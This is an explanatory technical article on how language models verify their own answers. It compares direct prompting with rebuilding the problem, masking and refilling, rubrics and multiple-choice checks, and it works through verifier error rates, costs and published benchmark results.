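# Structured self-verification schemes for language models: rebuilding the problem, masking and refilling, rubrics, and multiple-choice checks

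## What is self-verification, and why not just ask the model whether it is right?

Self-verification is a procedure in which a language model judges whether its own answer is correct, without an outside source of truth. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions and final answers when asked the same question twice. A program can sort the correct answers from the incorrect ones if there is an answer key or a set of software tests. Most questions have no answer key, and the model that wrote the answers is the most convenient judge.

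It is not obvious that self-verification should work, since the model knows nothing when checking an answer that it did not know when producing it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, trace the idea to the hypothesis that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. This clearly holds for a Sudoku, because a finished grid takes a minute to check and may take an hour to fill. The hypothesis fails for the date of a battle, because anyone able to check the date could have supplied it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped more in logic and mathematics than in factual recall.

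### What a judgment is good for

This section uses one word problem as an example throughout. Mia buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 away. How many pencils does she have left? The right answer is 51. Suppose a model solves the problem five times and gets 51 twice and 60 three times, where 60 comes from not subtracting the 9 pencils. The candidate answers are 51 and 60.

The simplest way to judge candidate answers is plain prompted verification, in which the model is given the question and one candidate and asked whether the candidate is correct. Lu and colleagues have the model reason in writing and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". A single verdict is coarse, so other researchers extract a number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use the probability that the model assigns to the answer being true. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi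 (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, ask for the verdict many times and average the results.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many solutions and returns the most frequent final answer, which in Mia's case is 60. It needs no judge. Correct solutions agree on the final answer, so voting works when mistakes lead to many different answers and fails when the same mistake keeps recurring. A verifier could still help when voting fails, provided at least one sampled solution reached the correct answer. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports that this was true of about 60% of the questions that majority voting got wrong.

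A verifier can recover such answers through best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. Zhao and colleagues give a striking case from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Of 200 solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, 124 ended in the same wrong answer and exactly one was right. The lone right solution had an average verdict of 0.98 and the popular wrong answer 0.36. Drawing more samples would not have rescued the vote, which only settles more firmly on whatever the model says most often. (Another wrong answer scored 0.76, so the margin was thinner than those two numbers suggest.)

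Scores can also serve as voting weights. If the verifier gives a weight of 0.3 to each of the three solutions ending in 60 and 0.8 to each of the two ending in 51, then 51 wins by 1.6 to 0.9.

Revision is a riskier use of self-verification. When an answer fails the check, the model gets that verdict as feedback, ideally with an explanation of what went wrong, and tries again. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish this from voting and ranking, which only choose among existing solutions and so need at least one to be correct. Revision can produce a correct answer when there wasn't one before, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

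Finally, a system can abstain. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, withhold the lowest-scoring answers and let the system say that it does not know. Abstaining requires scores that are comparable across questions, whereas best-of-N selection only requires the verifier to rank answers to the same question, such as 51 and 60.

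### How to measure a verifier

A verifier can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it calls correct, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it calls wrong. Many papers call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. How much harm each kind of error does depends on how many answers were correct to begin with.

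Take 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. On average it sorts them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66.5 | 3.5 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 90.5 | 9.5 | 100 |

Of the 90.5 accepted answers, 66.5 are right, or about 73%, compared with 70% without the check. More than a third of the rejected answers are also right.

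The general rule is short. Write p for the share of answers that are right, a for the share of right answers accepted, and f for the false acceptance rate. The share of right answers among those accepted, which statisticians call precision, is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f. Here a/f is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so acceptance raises the odds by only about a fifth, which is weak evidence. On harder questions, where only 20 answers in 100 are right, just 23% of the answers the same verifier accepted would be right.

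Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and the solver's own accuracy the "verifier gain", which is about 3.5 percentage points in the example. It predicts how much accuracy improves when a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested the prediction on 144 pairings of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the measured improvement followed it more closely at ten attempts than at three. The gain is an average over many questions, and resampling can't help on a question that the model never gets right, because there is no right answer for the verifier to accept.

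Plain accuracy makes this verifier look better than it is. It gives the correct verdict on 72.5 answers out of 100, but a verifier that accepted every answer would score 70. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The verifier in the example gets (95 + 20)/2 = 57.5%, while one that accepts everything gets 50%, the same as a coin flip. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in the form of executable programs, rescales the measure so that a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect verifier scores 100. On that scale, the example scores 15.

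Numbers like these occur in practice. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracies of 57.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 89.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 when checking solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems.

In the example, reducing false acceptances helps much more than reducing false rejections. If the verifier accepted all 70 right answers, 74% of the accepted answers would be right, hardly more than before. Halving the false acceptance rate to 40% would bring that share to 85%. When a verifier approves most answers, nearly all the room for improvement lies in catching wrong ones.

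Balanced accuracy can also hide important differences between verifiers. A strict verifier that accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones also scores 57.5%, yet 90% of the answers it accepts are right. It is much the better choice for a system that can keep sampling, although it needs six or seven attempts per accepted answer, while the lenient verifier needs little more than one. It is a poor choice for a system that revises every rejected answer, because it would send four out of five right answers back for rewriting. A single figure is therefore little guide to a verifier's usefulness unless both error rates are reported with it.

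### Why designers went around the direct question

Asking models directly whether their answers were right gave poor results early on. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) cites work in which models called more than 90% of answers correct, whether they were or not. Miao and colleagues offered three explanations, which together cover most of the case for structured schemes. These schemes replace the direct question with another task and treat its outcome as evidence of correctness.

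One explanation is that models train on web text, which contains many more worked solutions than careful checks of them, so a scheme that turns checking back into solving uses a skill the model has practised more. This explanation was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now, because developers can train models directly to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a method that shows a model its own answers and rewards it for judging them correctly. Models trained to reason at length also check as they go. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suspect that this is why a further round of self-verification added so little for the newer models.

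Miao and colleagues also argued that a direct check combines several tasks. The model has to understand what a line of the solution is for, gather the facts it depends on, and then test it. Separate prompts can split these tasks up. It is less clear how much this still helps, since a model that reasons in writing before its verdict can do the tasks in turn within a single call. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to label every step of a proof instead of giving the position of the first error, some models located that error better and others worse.

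Their remaining explanation is correlated errors, meaning that the checker repeats the mistakes it made as a solver. A model that overlooked the nine pencils while solving is likely to overlook them again while checking, and so accept 60. This explanation has held up best. Kadavath and colleagues had already noted that models tend to find their own samples more plausible. Lu and colleagues compared pairs of different models and found that the more closely a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, so better models alone do not solve the problem. If structured schemes still have something to offer, it is most likely a way to reduce these repeated mistakes.

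### Five ways of not asking directly

The schemes fall into five families. We can try each one on the wrong answer, 60, and its solution, "5 × 12 = 60, so Mia has 60 pencils."

- Rebuilding the problem: the model sees only the solution and writes the problem that it seems to solve, which in this case has no pencils given away. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, then have the model compare the conditions of the two problems (the facts that each one states), and the nine pencils turn up as a condition that the solution overlooked.
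- Masking and refilling: the scheme hides one condition, supplies a candidate answer and asks for the hidden value, which makes a "backward question": Mia buys 5 boxes of X pencils, gives 9 away and has 60 left, so what is X? The answer 51 would restore the original 12, whereas 60 leads to 13.8, and Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, count such matches and choose the candidate that has the most.
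- Redoing one step: the model states what a step is meant to achieve and then works it out afresh without seeing the original, as Miao and colleagues proposed. A fresh attempt at "pencils left" gives 60 − 9 = 51 and contradicts the solution, provided that the model listed the nine pencils among the facts that the step needs.
- Writing a rubric: the model first draws up a list of criteria for this one task, often yes/no questions such as "Does the solution subtract the pencils given away?" It then grades the solution on each criterion, as in the prompts of *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), and 60 fails.
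- Multiple choice: the candidates become lettered options, (A) 60, (B) 51, (C) none of the above, and the model picks a letter. Ren and colleagues use the probabilities of the letters to select an answer, and the probability of "none of the above" as a warning that the selected answer may be wrong too.

These families differ in whether a program or the model does the comparing. With a masked number, a program can check whether the model's answer matches the original 12 in the question. When the model has rebuilt a problem or redone a step, the model itself must decide whether two pieces of text agree, and with a rubric it must decide whether a criterion holds. Both are narrower versions of asking the model whether its answer is right.

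A model can also repeat its original error in an indirect task. Suppose the model misreads "gives 9 pencils away" as "receives 9 pencils" and answers 69. If it misreads the backward question in the same way, it solves 5X + 9 = 69 and gets X = 12, which matches the original problem, so the wrong answer passes the check.

Indirect tasks also take more computation. Jiang and colleagues draw eight attempts at every backward question, so checking two candidates with three numbers to mask takes 48 calls to the model. The same number of calls could produce 24 direct verdicts on each candidate, or 48 further votes. A fair test is therefore compute-matched, meaning that every method gets the same number of calls or tokens.

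The table compares the families with the direct question. Rubric schemes have two entries under output because some, including *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) and the checklist judge in *RubricBench* (2026), use the criteria to choose between two answers.

| Procedure | What the model regenerates | What the scheme compares | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted verification | Nothing | Nothing; the model judges the candidate directly | A verdict, or a score from a probability or repeated verdicts |
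| Rebuilding the problem | The whole problem, from the solution | Conditions and question of the original and rebuilt problems | An explanation: conditions overlooked or invented, or a question misread |
| Masking and refilling | One hidden condition, from the candidate answer | The restored value and the original value | A score: the number of matches |
| Redoing one step | Each step in turn, without sight of the original | The new step and the original step | A score for the whole solution |
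| Writing a rubric | Nothing; the model writes criteria for the task | The answer and each criterion | A pass or fail on each criterion, or a choice between two answers |
| Multiple choice | Nothing | The candidates with one another | A choice, with a probability for each option |

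## How well does plain prompted verification work?

A structured scheme is worth its extra model calls only if it works better than asking the model directly whether a solution is correct. In 2023, asking directly worked very poorly. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, solve problems from six datasets. From each dataset they took 50 solutions with sound reasoning and 50 with a mistake. They then showed the model each whole solution and told it to think step by step about whether the reasoning was correct.

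Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 approved nearly every solution, sound or flawed. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, it accepted 98% of the sound solutions and 96% of the flawed ones. On MATH, which contains competition problems, it accepted 100% of the sound solutions and 96% of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy was between 50% and 52% on every dataset. Acceptance multiplied the odds that a GSM8K solution was sound by only a/f = 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, so the verdict carried almost no information. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made the model accept even more flawed solutions, 98% of them on GSM8K and all 50 on MATH.

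The test was stricter than answer selection requires, because a solution counted as flawed if any step was wrong, even when the final answer was right. In one example, GPT-3.5 miscounts both the ways to roll more than 3 on a die and the ways to roll two even numbers, but still gets the correct difference of 25%. Accepting that solution does no harm if only the final answer matters. However, lucky solutions like this probably don't explain why the checker rejected only two of 50 flawed solutions.

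Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material in the prompt caused the poor results. A single step may depend on two or three facts, but the prompt contains the whole question and every earlier step. They proposed a format in which the solver lists the facts each step depends on, so that the checker can judge the step from those facts alone.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked five models to name the first faulty step in a solution or state that there was none. The 2,186 solutions came from Google's PaLM 2 and covered five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the models, answered correctly for 40% of the solutions when it saw each one whole and for 53% when it judged one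 step at a time. GPT-3.5 stayed under 15%. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, reached 25% at most.

When the model checked a solution step by step, each extra call added another chance of a false alarm, and accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell as the number of calls and the length of the outputs grew. A checker that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound ten-step solutions. Results also varied widely between tasks. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it scored 91% on shuffled objects and 10% on logical deduction.

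In the same experiments, a model could often produce a correct solution once Tyen and colleagues told it where its first mistake was, which suggests that finding the mistake was the bottleneck.

### Two hundred solutions, fifty verdicts each

By early 2025 it was possible to get much more out of the direct question, mainly by asking it many more times. The procedure of Zhao and colleagues runs as follows:

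1. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes 200 solutions to a question, at a high temperature (a setting that makes its samples more varied).
2. The same model gives 50 separate verdicts on each solution. Each time, it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, scans for errors, and decides whether the final answer is correct.
3. The share of verdicts that call a solution correct becomes its score.
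4. The solution with the highest score wins, except that the model compares the leaders in pairs if the top three score within five percentage points of one another and disagree on the answer.

To save money, on every benchmark except AIME the procedure starts with ten verdicts per solution and drops those that score below 0.2.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark that includes competition mathematics and logic puzzles.

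| Benchmark (questions) | One solution | Majority vote of 200 | Direct scores only | Direct scores and pairwise tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

The full procedure beats majority voting on all four benchmarks, but part of the gain comes from the tie-break, a multiple-choice check. Direct scores alone do slightly worse than voting on MATH, where the top three solutions averaged a score of nearly 0.9, which left little room to tell them apart. On LiveBench Reasoning, direct scores account for 19 of the 22 extra correct answers. That result is the most convincing, because each figure comes from a single run and the lead on AIME is only four questions.

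Averaging helps because a single verdict is a random draw. On the AIME problem described earlier, the only correct solution scored 0.98 and the best-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76. A single verdict would mark that wrong answer correct about three times in four, so the two could easily tie. The standard error of a score s over m verdicts is √(s(1 − s)/m). For s = 0.76 and m = 50, that is about 0.06, well below the 0.22 gap between the two scores.

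Sampling more verdicts on the same solution reduces noise but not bias. If a model accepts a particular wrong solution nine times in ten, fifty verdicts will give a more precise estimate of that rate but won't correct the error.

Zhao and colleagues found that the procedure answered a larger share of questions correctly as the pool of solutions grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that could score well by luck. They counted only questions that the majority vote got wrong and for which at least one solution was right. They think a larger pool helps because it is more likely to contain a clean solution. The checker may reject a solution that reaches the right answer but skips a justification or makes a minor error along the way.

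The procedure failed to select many right answers that were in the pools. At least one solution was right for 495 of the 500 MATH questions and 11 of the 15 AIME questions. Voting missed 35 of these MATH questions and 7 of these AIME questions, and the full procedure raised the totals by 7 and 4. It scored lower than voting on LiveBench's olympiad questions (22.7% versus 25.0%), which the researchers attributed to the questions' unusual format.

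### What the verdicts cost

A verdict on an AIME solution took about 13,000 output tokens. Checking 200 solutions with 50 verdicts each therefore takes 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at roughly $5 per million. Dropping weak solutions after ten verdicts cuts the cost to about $200. Using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and much cheaper model, for the checking brings it to $12.

The $12 version uses Flash as the checker, so it is no longer self-verification, and it loses much of the benefit. It scored 456 on MATH, which is below the majority vote, and 84 on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 97.

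Since the full procedure makes up to 10,500 calls where voting makes 200, one might suspect that the extra computation does all the work. But extra votes did not help. With 1,000 solutions, majority voting scored 3 on AIME, 460 on MATH, 120 on LiveBench Math and 73 on LiveBench Reasoning, hardly different from its scores with 200. On AIME, 10,000 votes were no more accurate than 50. That is close to a comparison at equal numbers of calls, and direct verdicts win it, though on only 15 questions. (The match in tokens is looser, because a verdict ran longer than a solution, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens.)

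### Rewriting the solution and splitting the check

Zhao and colleagues used a more elaborate prompt than "is this correct?", so they measured what its parts contribute. Their test set had 1,080 solutions to 54 of the hardest MATH questions and 120 solutions to six questions from AIME 2023. The model judged each solution 20 times, and a solution failed if the model reported an error more often than a cutoff allowed. They chose the cutoff so that correct solutions failed about as often as incorrect ones passed.

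Because this checker looks for errors, the paper calls a wrongly rejected solution a "false positive". In the table that is a false rejection.

| Prompt | MATH: false rejection | MATH: false acceptance | AIME: false rejection | AIME: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with rewriting | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shorter version | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
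| Check split across conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Rewriting a solution as lemmas and proofs helped slightly, by one or two points on MATH and four or five on AIME, though the AIME set had only six questions, too few to be reliable. Even without rewriting, the direct question kept both error rates under 20%, far below GPT-3.5's 96% false acceptance rate. However, the comparison favors the newer result, because finding a cutoff that achieves those error rates requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

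Splitting the check across separate conversations, each examining a piece of the solution, made both kinds of error more common. This goes against the advice that Ling and colleagues drew from GPT-3.5's failures, but their format gives the checker the facts that each step depends on, which a piece of an ordinary solution may lack. That difference may matter. Zhao and colleagues blame poor calibration and a tendency to flag errors that are not there, which fits the false alarms that Tyen and colleagues saw when they checked step by step. We can't assume that a structured scheme improves verification by breaking the check into parts.

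### Single verdicts from newer models

The same team also built a benchmark from hard cases left over from its search experiments. Each entry pairs a right and a wrong solution by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and other models judge one solution at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 77% of the right solutions and 69% of the wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 90% and 78%, so neither model reliably distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example of a model trained to reason at length before answering, accepted every right solution and only 31% of the wrong ones.

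Taking the majority of five verdicts raised Claude's false acceptance rate to 83% and lowered o1-preview's to 21%, because repetition amplifies a model's existing tendency to accept or reject. So although taking fifty verdicts worked with Gemini, asking repeatedly will not necessarily fix a weak checker.

These models are old, and the 2026 results are better but uneven. Three benchmarks test recent models on mathematical proofs, where the verifier has no final answer to check against.

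*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the most favorable result. Google's Gemini 3.1 distinguished correct equational proofs (chains of equations) from flawed ones with 98% accuracy (guessing would score 50%). Its score fell by about five points when it also had to explain its judgment in detail, and the other leading models' scores fell more.

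*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracy from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller open models accepted more flawed proofs and gave less consistent verdicts when asked again.

On *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the old bias towards approval is still plain to see. These are its results under the more lenient of two ways of scoring, with balanced accuracy worked out from them:

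| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 35% | 66% |

A likely reason for the spread is that the errors differ in kind. A checker can point to a broken step in a chain of equations, but a flawed proof in advanced mathematics may read well throughout and lack only one justification. How good current models are at direct checking therefore depends on which errors they are checking for.

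Models can also be too strict. In the equational test, Claude Sonnet 4 recognized only 27 of the 103 correct proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that one grading prompt cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because it made the model reject correct proofs. Since the wording of the direct question can shift a model from too lenient to too strict, outperforming one badly worded question doesn't show that a structured scheme is better than plain prompting.

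### When the answers are the model's own

The 2026 proof results measure checking in general. Self-verification is harder because the checker tends to miss the same errors the solver missed. Lu and colleagues have the broadest evidence on it. Their prompt asks the model to act as a teacher grading a student, without telling it whose answer it is grading. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Self-verification produced the smallest gain, and almost none for the newer models.

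The effect of training is the most troubling part of that study. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after the training that teaches them to reason. The training raised their accuracy as solvers by 35.4 points and made them better at checking other families' answers. Yet they accepted more of their own wrong answers than before, and the gain from self-verification shrank. A benchmark score for checking other models' work may therefore say little about self-verification. (The study covers open models of up to 72 billion parameters, well below the largest systems.)

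Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked when a model's judgment of its own answer adds information that we could not get without this extra step. Five small open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw its own answer in a second prompt and had to judge it true or false. The models wrote no reasoning, and the probability they gave to "True" was the score.

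The alternative that needs no extra model call is the probability the model gave its chosen option when it answered. The two common ways to compute it are to average or to sum the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. Phalod compared the scores by the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 means the score is uninformative.

For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the verdict reached 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the averaged probability and 0.753 for the sum. If the system kept only the highest-scoring half of its answers, 12% of those kept would be wrong using the verdict, compared with 36% using the averaged probability and 15% using the sum.

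On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model's verdict reached only 0.667, while the summed probability reached 0.742. TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell to 0.363, meaning that its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones. This pattern would make sense if a model can catch a slip in reasoning but not a false belief, since it still holds that belief when it checks. Phalod does not go that far, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also did badly on both benchmarks, but it had no room to reason and answered only 28% of the ARC questions correctly, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models.

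Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested more directly how a model's knowledge affects its ability to check its own answers. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they could separate questions about material in that data from questions about later events. When the 32-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, its verdicts were right 80–84% of the time on familiar material and 53–55% of the time on later events. They conclude that self-assessment works on trained content but breaks down outside it.

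The figures don't establish that. The model had answered 80–83% of the familiar questions correctly, so a checker that accepted every answer would have scored about the same. On the later events, 44% of its answers were right, so a checker that rejected every answer would have scored 56%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 76% of the familiar academic questions correctly, but only 28% of its verdicts were right, roughly what a checker that rejects nearly everything would score. Without the rates at which each model accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, we can't tell how well either could recognize its own mistakes.

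### When a verdict should overrule the vote

A verdict can be informative and still do harm, because the vote is informative too. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, work out how strong the verdict has to be. Suppose that most samples favour one answer and the verifier accepts a rival. Switching to the rival pays only if

a/f > (odds that the majority answer is right) / (odds that the rival is right),

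where a/f is, as before, the share of right answers accepted divided by the false acceptance rate.

These odds are estimates from small models that answered each GSM8K problem four times. An answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time, or about 0.11 to 1. To overturn a 3–1 vote, the verifier's acceptance must therefore multiply the single-vote answer's odds by more than 32. The required factor is nearly 10 for a single-vote answer to win a 2–1–1 split, and anything above 1 is enough to break a 2–2 tie.

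When the small models checked their own solutions, their acceptances had a ratio of 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, which is only enough to break a tie. Letting the models overrule the vote lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH-500. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, given the same solutions and the same prompt, reached ratios of 47.5 and 11.8 and raised accuracy by 5.0 and 5.9 points.

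The prompt in those self-checks required the checker to quote the problem and mark whether each solution's assumptions matched it, instead of using the plain question. The small models often quoted the right sentence and then misread it. One model copied out a rule that payment starts only after the fourth mowing, then approved a solution that charged for every mowing. However, the condition on a/f applies to any verifier, including one that answers the plain question.

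It also helps explain the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the prompt test, its 20 combined verdicts had a ratio of 0.86/0.17, or about 5, on MATH and 0.93/0.07, or about 13, on AIME. The majority answer was right for 92% of the MATH questions, so a verifier that ignores the vote can lose many correct answers, and direct scores alone did slightly worse than the vote. On AIME the majority was right for only 4 of 15 questions, so even a moderately reliable verdict can improve on it.

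## How can rebuilding the problem from the solution expose a mistake?

A direct verdict requires the model to notice, while reading, that a solution answers a slightly different problem from the one posed. RCoT (short for Reversing Chain-of-Thought), the rebuilding procedure of Xue and colleagues, makes such a mistake show up as a difference between two problems. It runs as follows:

1. The model solves the problem.
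2. A new prompt contains the solution but not the problem, and the model writes the problem that the solution seems to answer.
3. The model splits both problems into lists of conditions, leaving out any that do not matter for the calculation.
4. The model decides whether each original condition follows from the rebuilt list. If one does not, the solution has overlooked or changed it. The model then tests each rebuilt condition against the original list, and any that does not follow is an invention.
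5. The model decides whether the two problems ask the same question.
6. If everything matches, the solution stands. Otherwise the model receives a list of the mismatches, with reasons, and revises its solution.

One of the paper's examples concerns a bridge that can carry 5,000 pounds. A truck and its driver weigh 3,755 pounds, each box weighs 15 pounds, and the question is how many boxes the truck can take across. The answer is 1,245/15 = 83. ChatGPT assumed that the 15 pounds covered only the contents, added a pound for the box itself, and got 1,245/16, or 77 whole boxes. The paper does not print the problem rebuilt from this solution, but the two lists should look like this:

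| Original problem | Rebuilt problem |
|---|---|
| The bridge carries at most 5,000 pounds | The bridge carries at most 5,000 pounds |
| The driver and empty truck weigh 3,755 pounds | The driver and empty truck weigh 3,755 pounds |
| Each box weighs 15 pounds | Each box weighs 16 pounds |

The feedback would mention both the 15-pound condition, which does not follow from the rebuilt list, and the 16-pound condition, which does not follow from the original one. The paper does show a full run for a simpler mistake. Lana has 72 nickels and puts them in stacks of 8, but ChatGPT divided by 5 and answered 14. The rebuilt problem had "piles of 5". Comparing it with the original exposed the change, and ChatGPT revised its answer to 9.

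Xue and colleagues put the number of condition comparisons at nm for lists of n and m conditions, but their method needs only n + m prompts for these, because each prompt tests one condition against the whole of the other list. One more prompt compares the questions. The bridge problem therefore takes six condition comparisons instead of nine, and two lists of ten take 20 instead of 100. Even so, RCoT used an average of 1,831 tokens per problem, about as many as ten sampled solutions.

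### How much comes from finding the mistake?

Xue and colleagues tested the procedure on seven sets of arithmetic problems, using up to three samples of 256 problems from each. ChatGPT improved on all seven when its prompt contained no worked examples. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.0% on GSM8K, from 51.3% to 55.5% on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), and from 66.7% to 71.7% on a set of calendar questions. The smallest gain across the seven sets was 1.1 points. LLaMA-13B-Chat, a much weaker open model from Meta, improved from 36.9% to 39.8% on GSM8K. These gains are modest, since three points on 256 problems is about eight problems.

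The procedure both detects mistakes and explains them, and either could have caused the improvement, so Xue and colleagues tested it with parts removed. SVAMP, in the last column, is a set of short word problems.

| Version, with ChatGPT | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
| Full RCoT | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Detection, then a bare verdict of "wrong" | 80.0% | 52.3% | 78.9% |
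| No detection; always told to double-check | 79.3% | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| One overall comparison of the two problems | 74.2% | 49.6% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised its score by one point, and also giving the reasons added two more. The pattern was similar on AQuA, but on SVAMP most of the gain came from just telling the model that its answer was wrong.

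Accuracy fell from 79.0% with no checking to 74.2% when the model made one overall comparison. The comparison must have flagged correct solutions that the model then made wrong, because missing a mistake leaves the solution unchanged. It also missed real differences. In one problem, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3. The rebuilt problem grouped all the items. ChatGPT called the two problems equivalent when it compared them whole, but caught the change when it checked that condition separately.

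Splitting the check into small comparisons helped in RCoT, but splitting hurt when Zhao and colleagues tried it with Gemini. A likely reason for the difference is that each comparison in RCoT includes everything needed to answer it, namely one condition and the complete list of conditions from the other problem.

The researchers also wrote their own feedback on GSM8K solutions. Accuracy reached 86.3% when they said only that an answer was wrong, and 94.6% when they also explained why. Their verdict alone led to higher accuracy than RCoT's verdict and explanations together, which suggests that detecting mistakes was a serious weakness of RCoT. Human explanations also helped more, raising accuracy by 8.3 points compared with 2.0 for RCoT's.

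Xue and colleagues compared RCoT with majority voting using a similar number of tokens. Three RCoT runs per problem, combined with voting, averaged 84.5% accuracy across the seven datasets and used 5,453 tokens. A vote among 30 ordinary solutions averaged 83.5% and used 5,615 tokens. RCoT with voting scored higher on six datasets and lower on the calendar questions.

That one-point lead is weak evidence for the check itself. A single RCoT run averaged only 79.4%, and going from one run to three raised accuracy on AQuA from 56.3% to 72.8%, so much of the benefit came from sampling several times. The paper reports no result for a vote among ten solutions, which would use about as many tokens as a single RCoT run and might well beat it. It also doesn't compare RCoT with repeated direct verdicts using the same number of tokens. Its "double-check" baseline is a one-line reminder to the solver,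 a much weaker test than plain prompted verification.

### Which mistakes change the problem?

RCoT is based on the assumption that a problem rebuilt from a faulty solution will differ from the original. To see how often the method helps, Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by hand and checked whether RCoT had found the reason for each error.

| Mistake | Solutions | Reason found |
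|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented or altered a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, including calculation and logic errors | 55 | 0 |

RCoT explained 26 of the 45 mistakes it was designed to catch and none of the other 55. The example of Mia's pencils illustrates why it fails on the others. Suppose a solution reads "5 × 12 = 60, and 60 − 9 = 41, so Mia has 41 pencils left." The problem rebuilt from it has 5 boxes of 12 pencils, 9 pencils given away, and a question about how many are left. Every condition matches the original, and no step of the procedure recalculates 60 − 9, so the wrong answer of 41 passes.

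A solution can therefore be faithful to the problem and still be wrong. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that RCoT has difficulty detecting calculation errors, and they suggest combining it with a method that does the arithmetic in code. Masking a condition and solving for it from the answer could also catch this mistake, since an answer of 41 implies boxes of 10 pencils.

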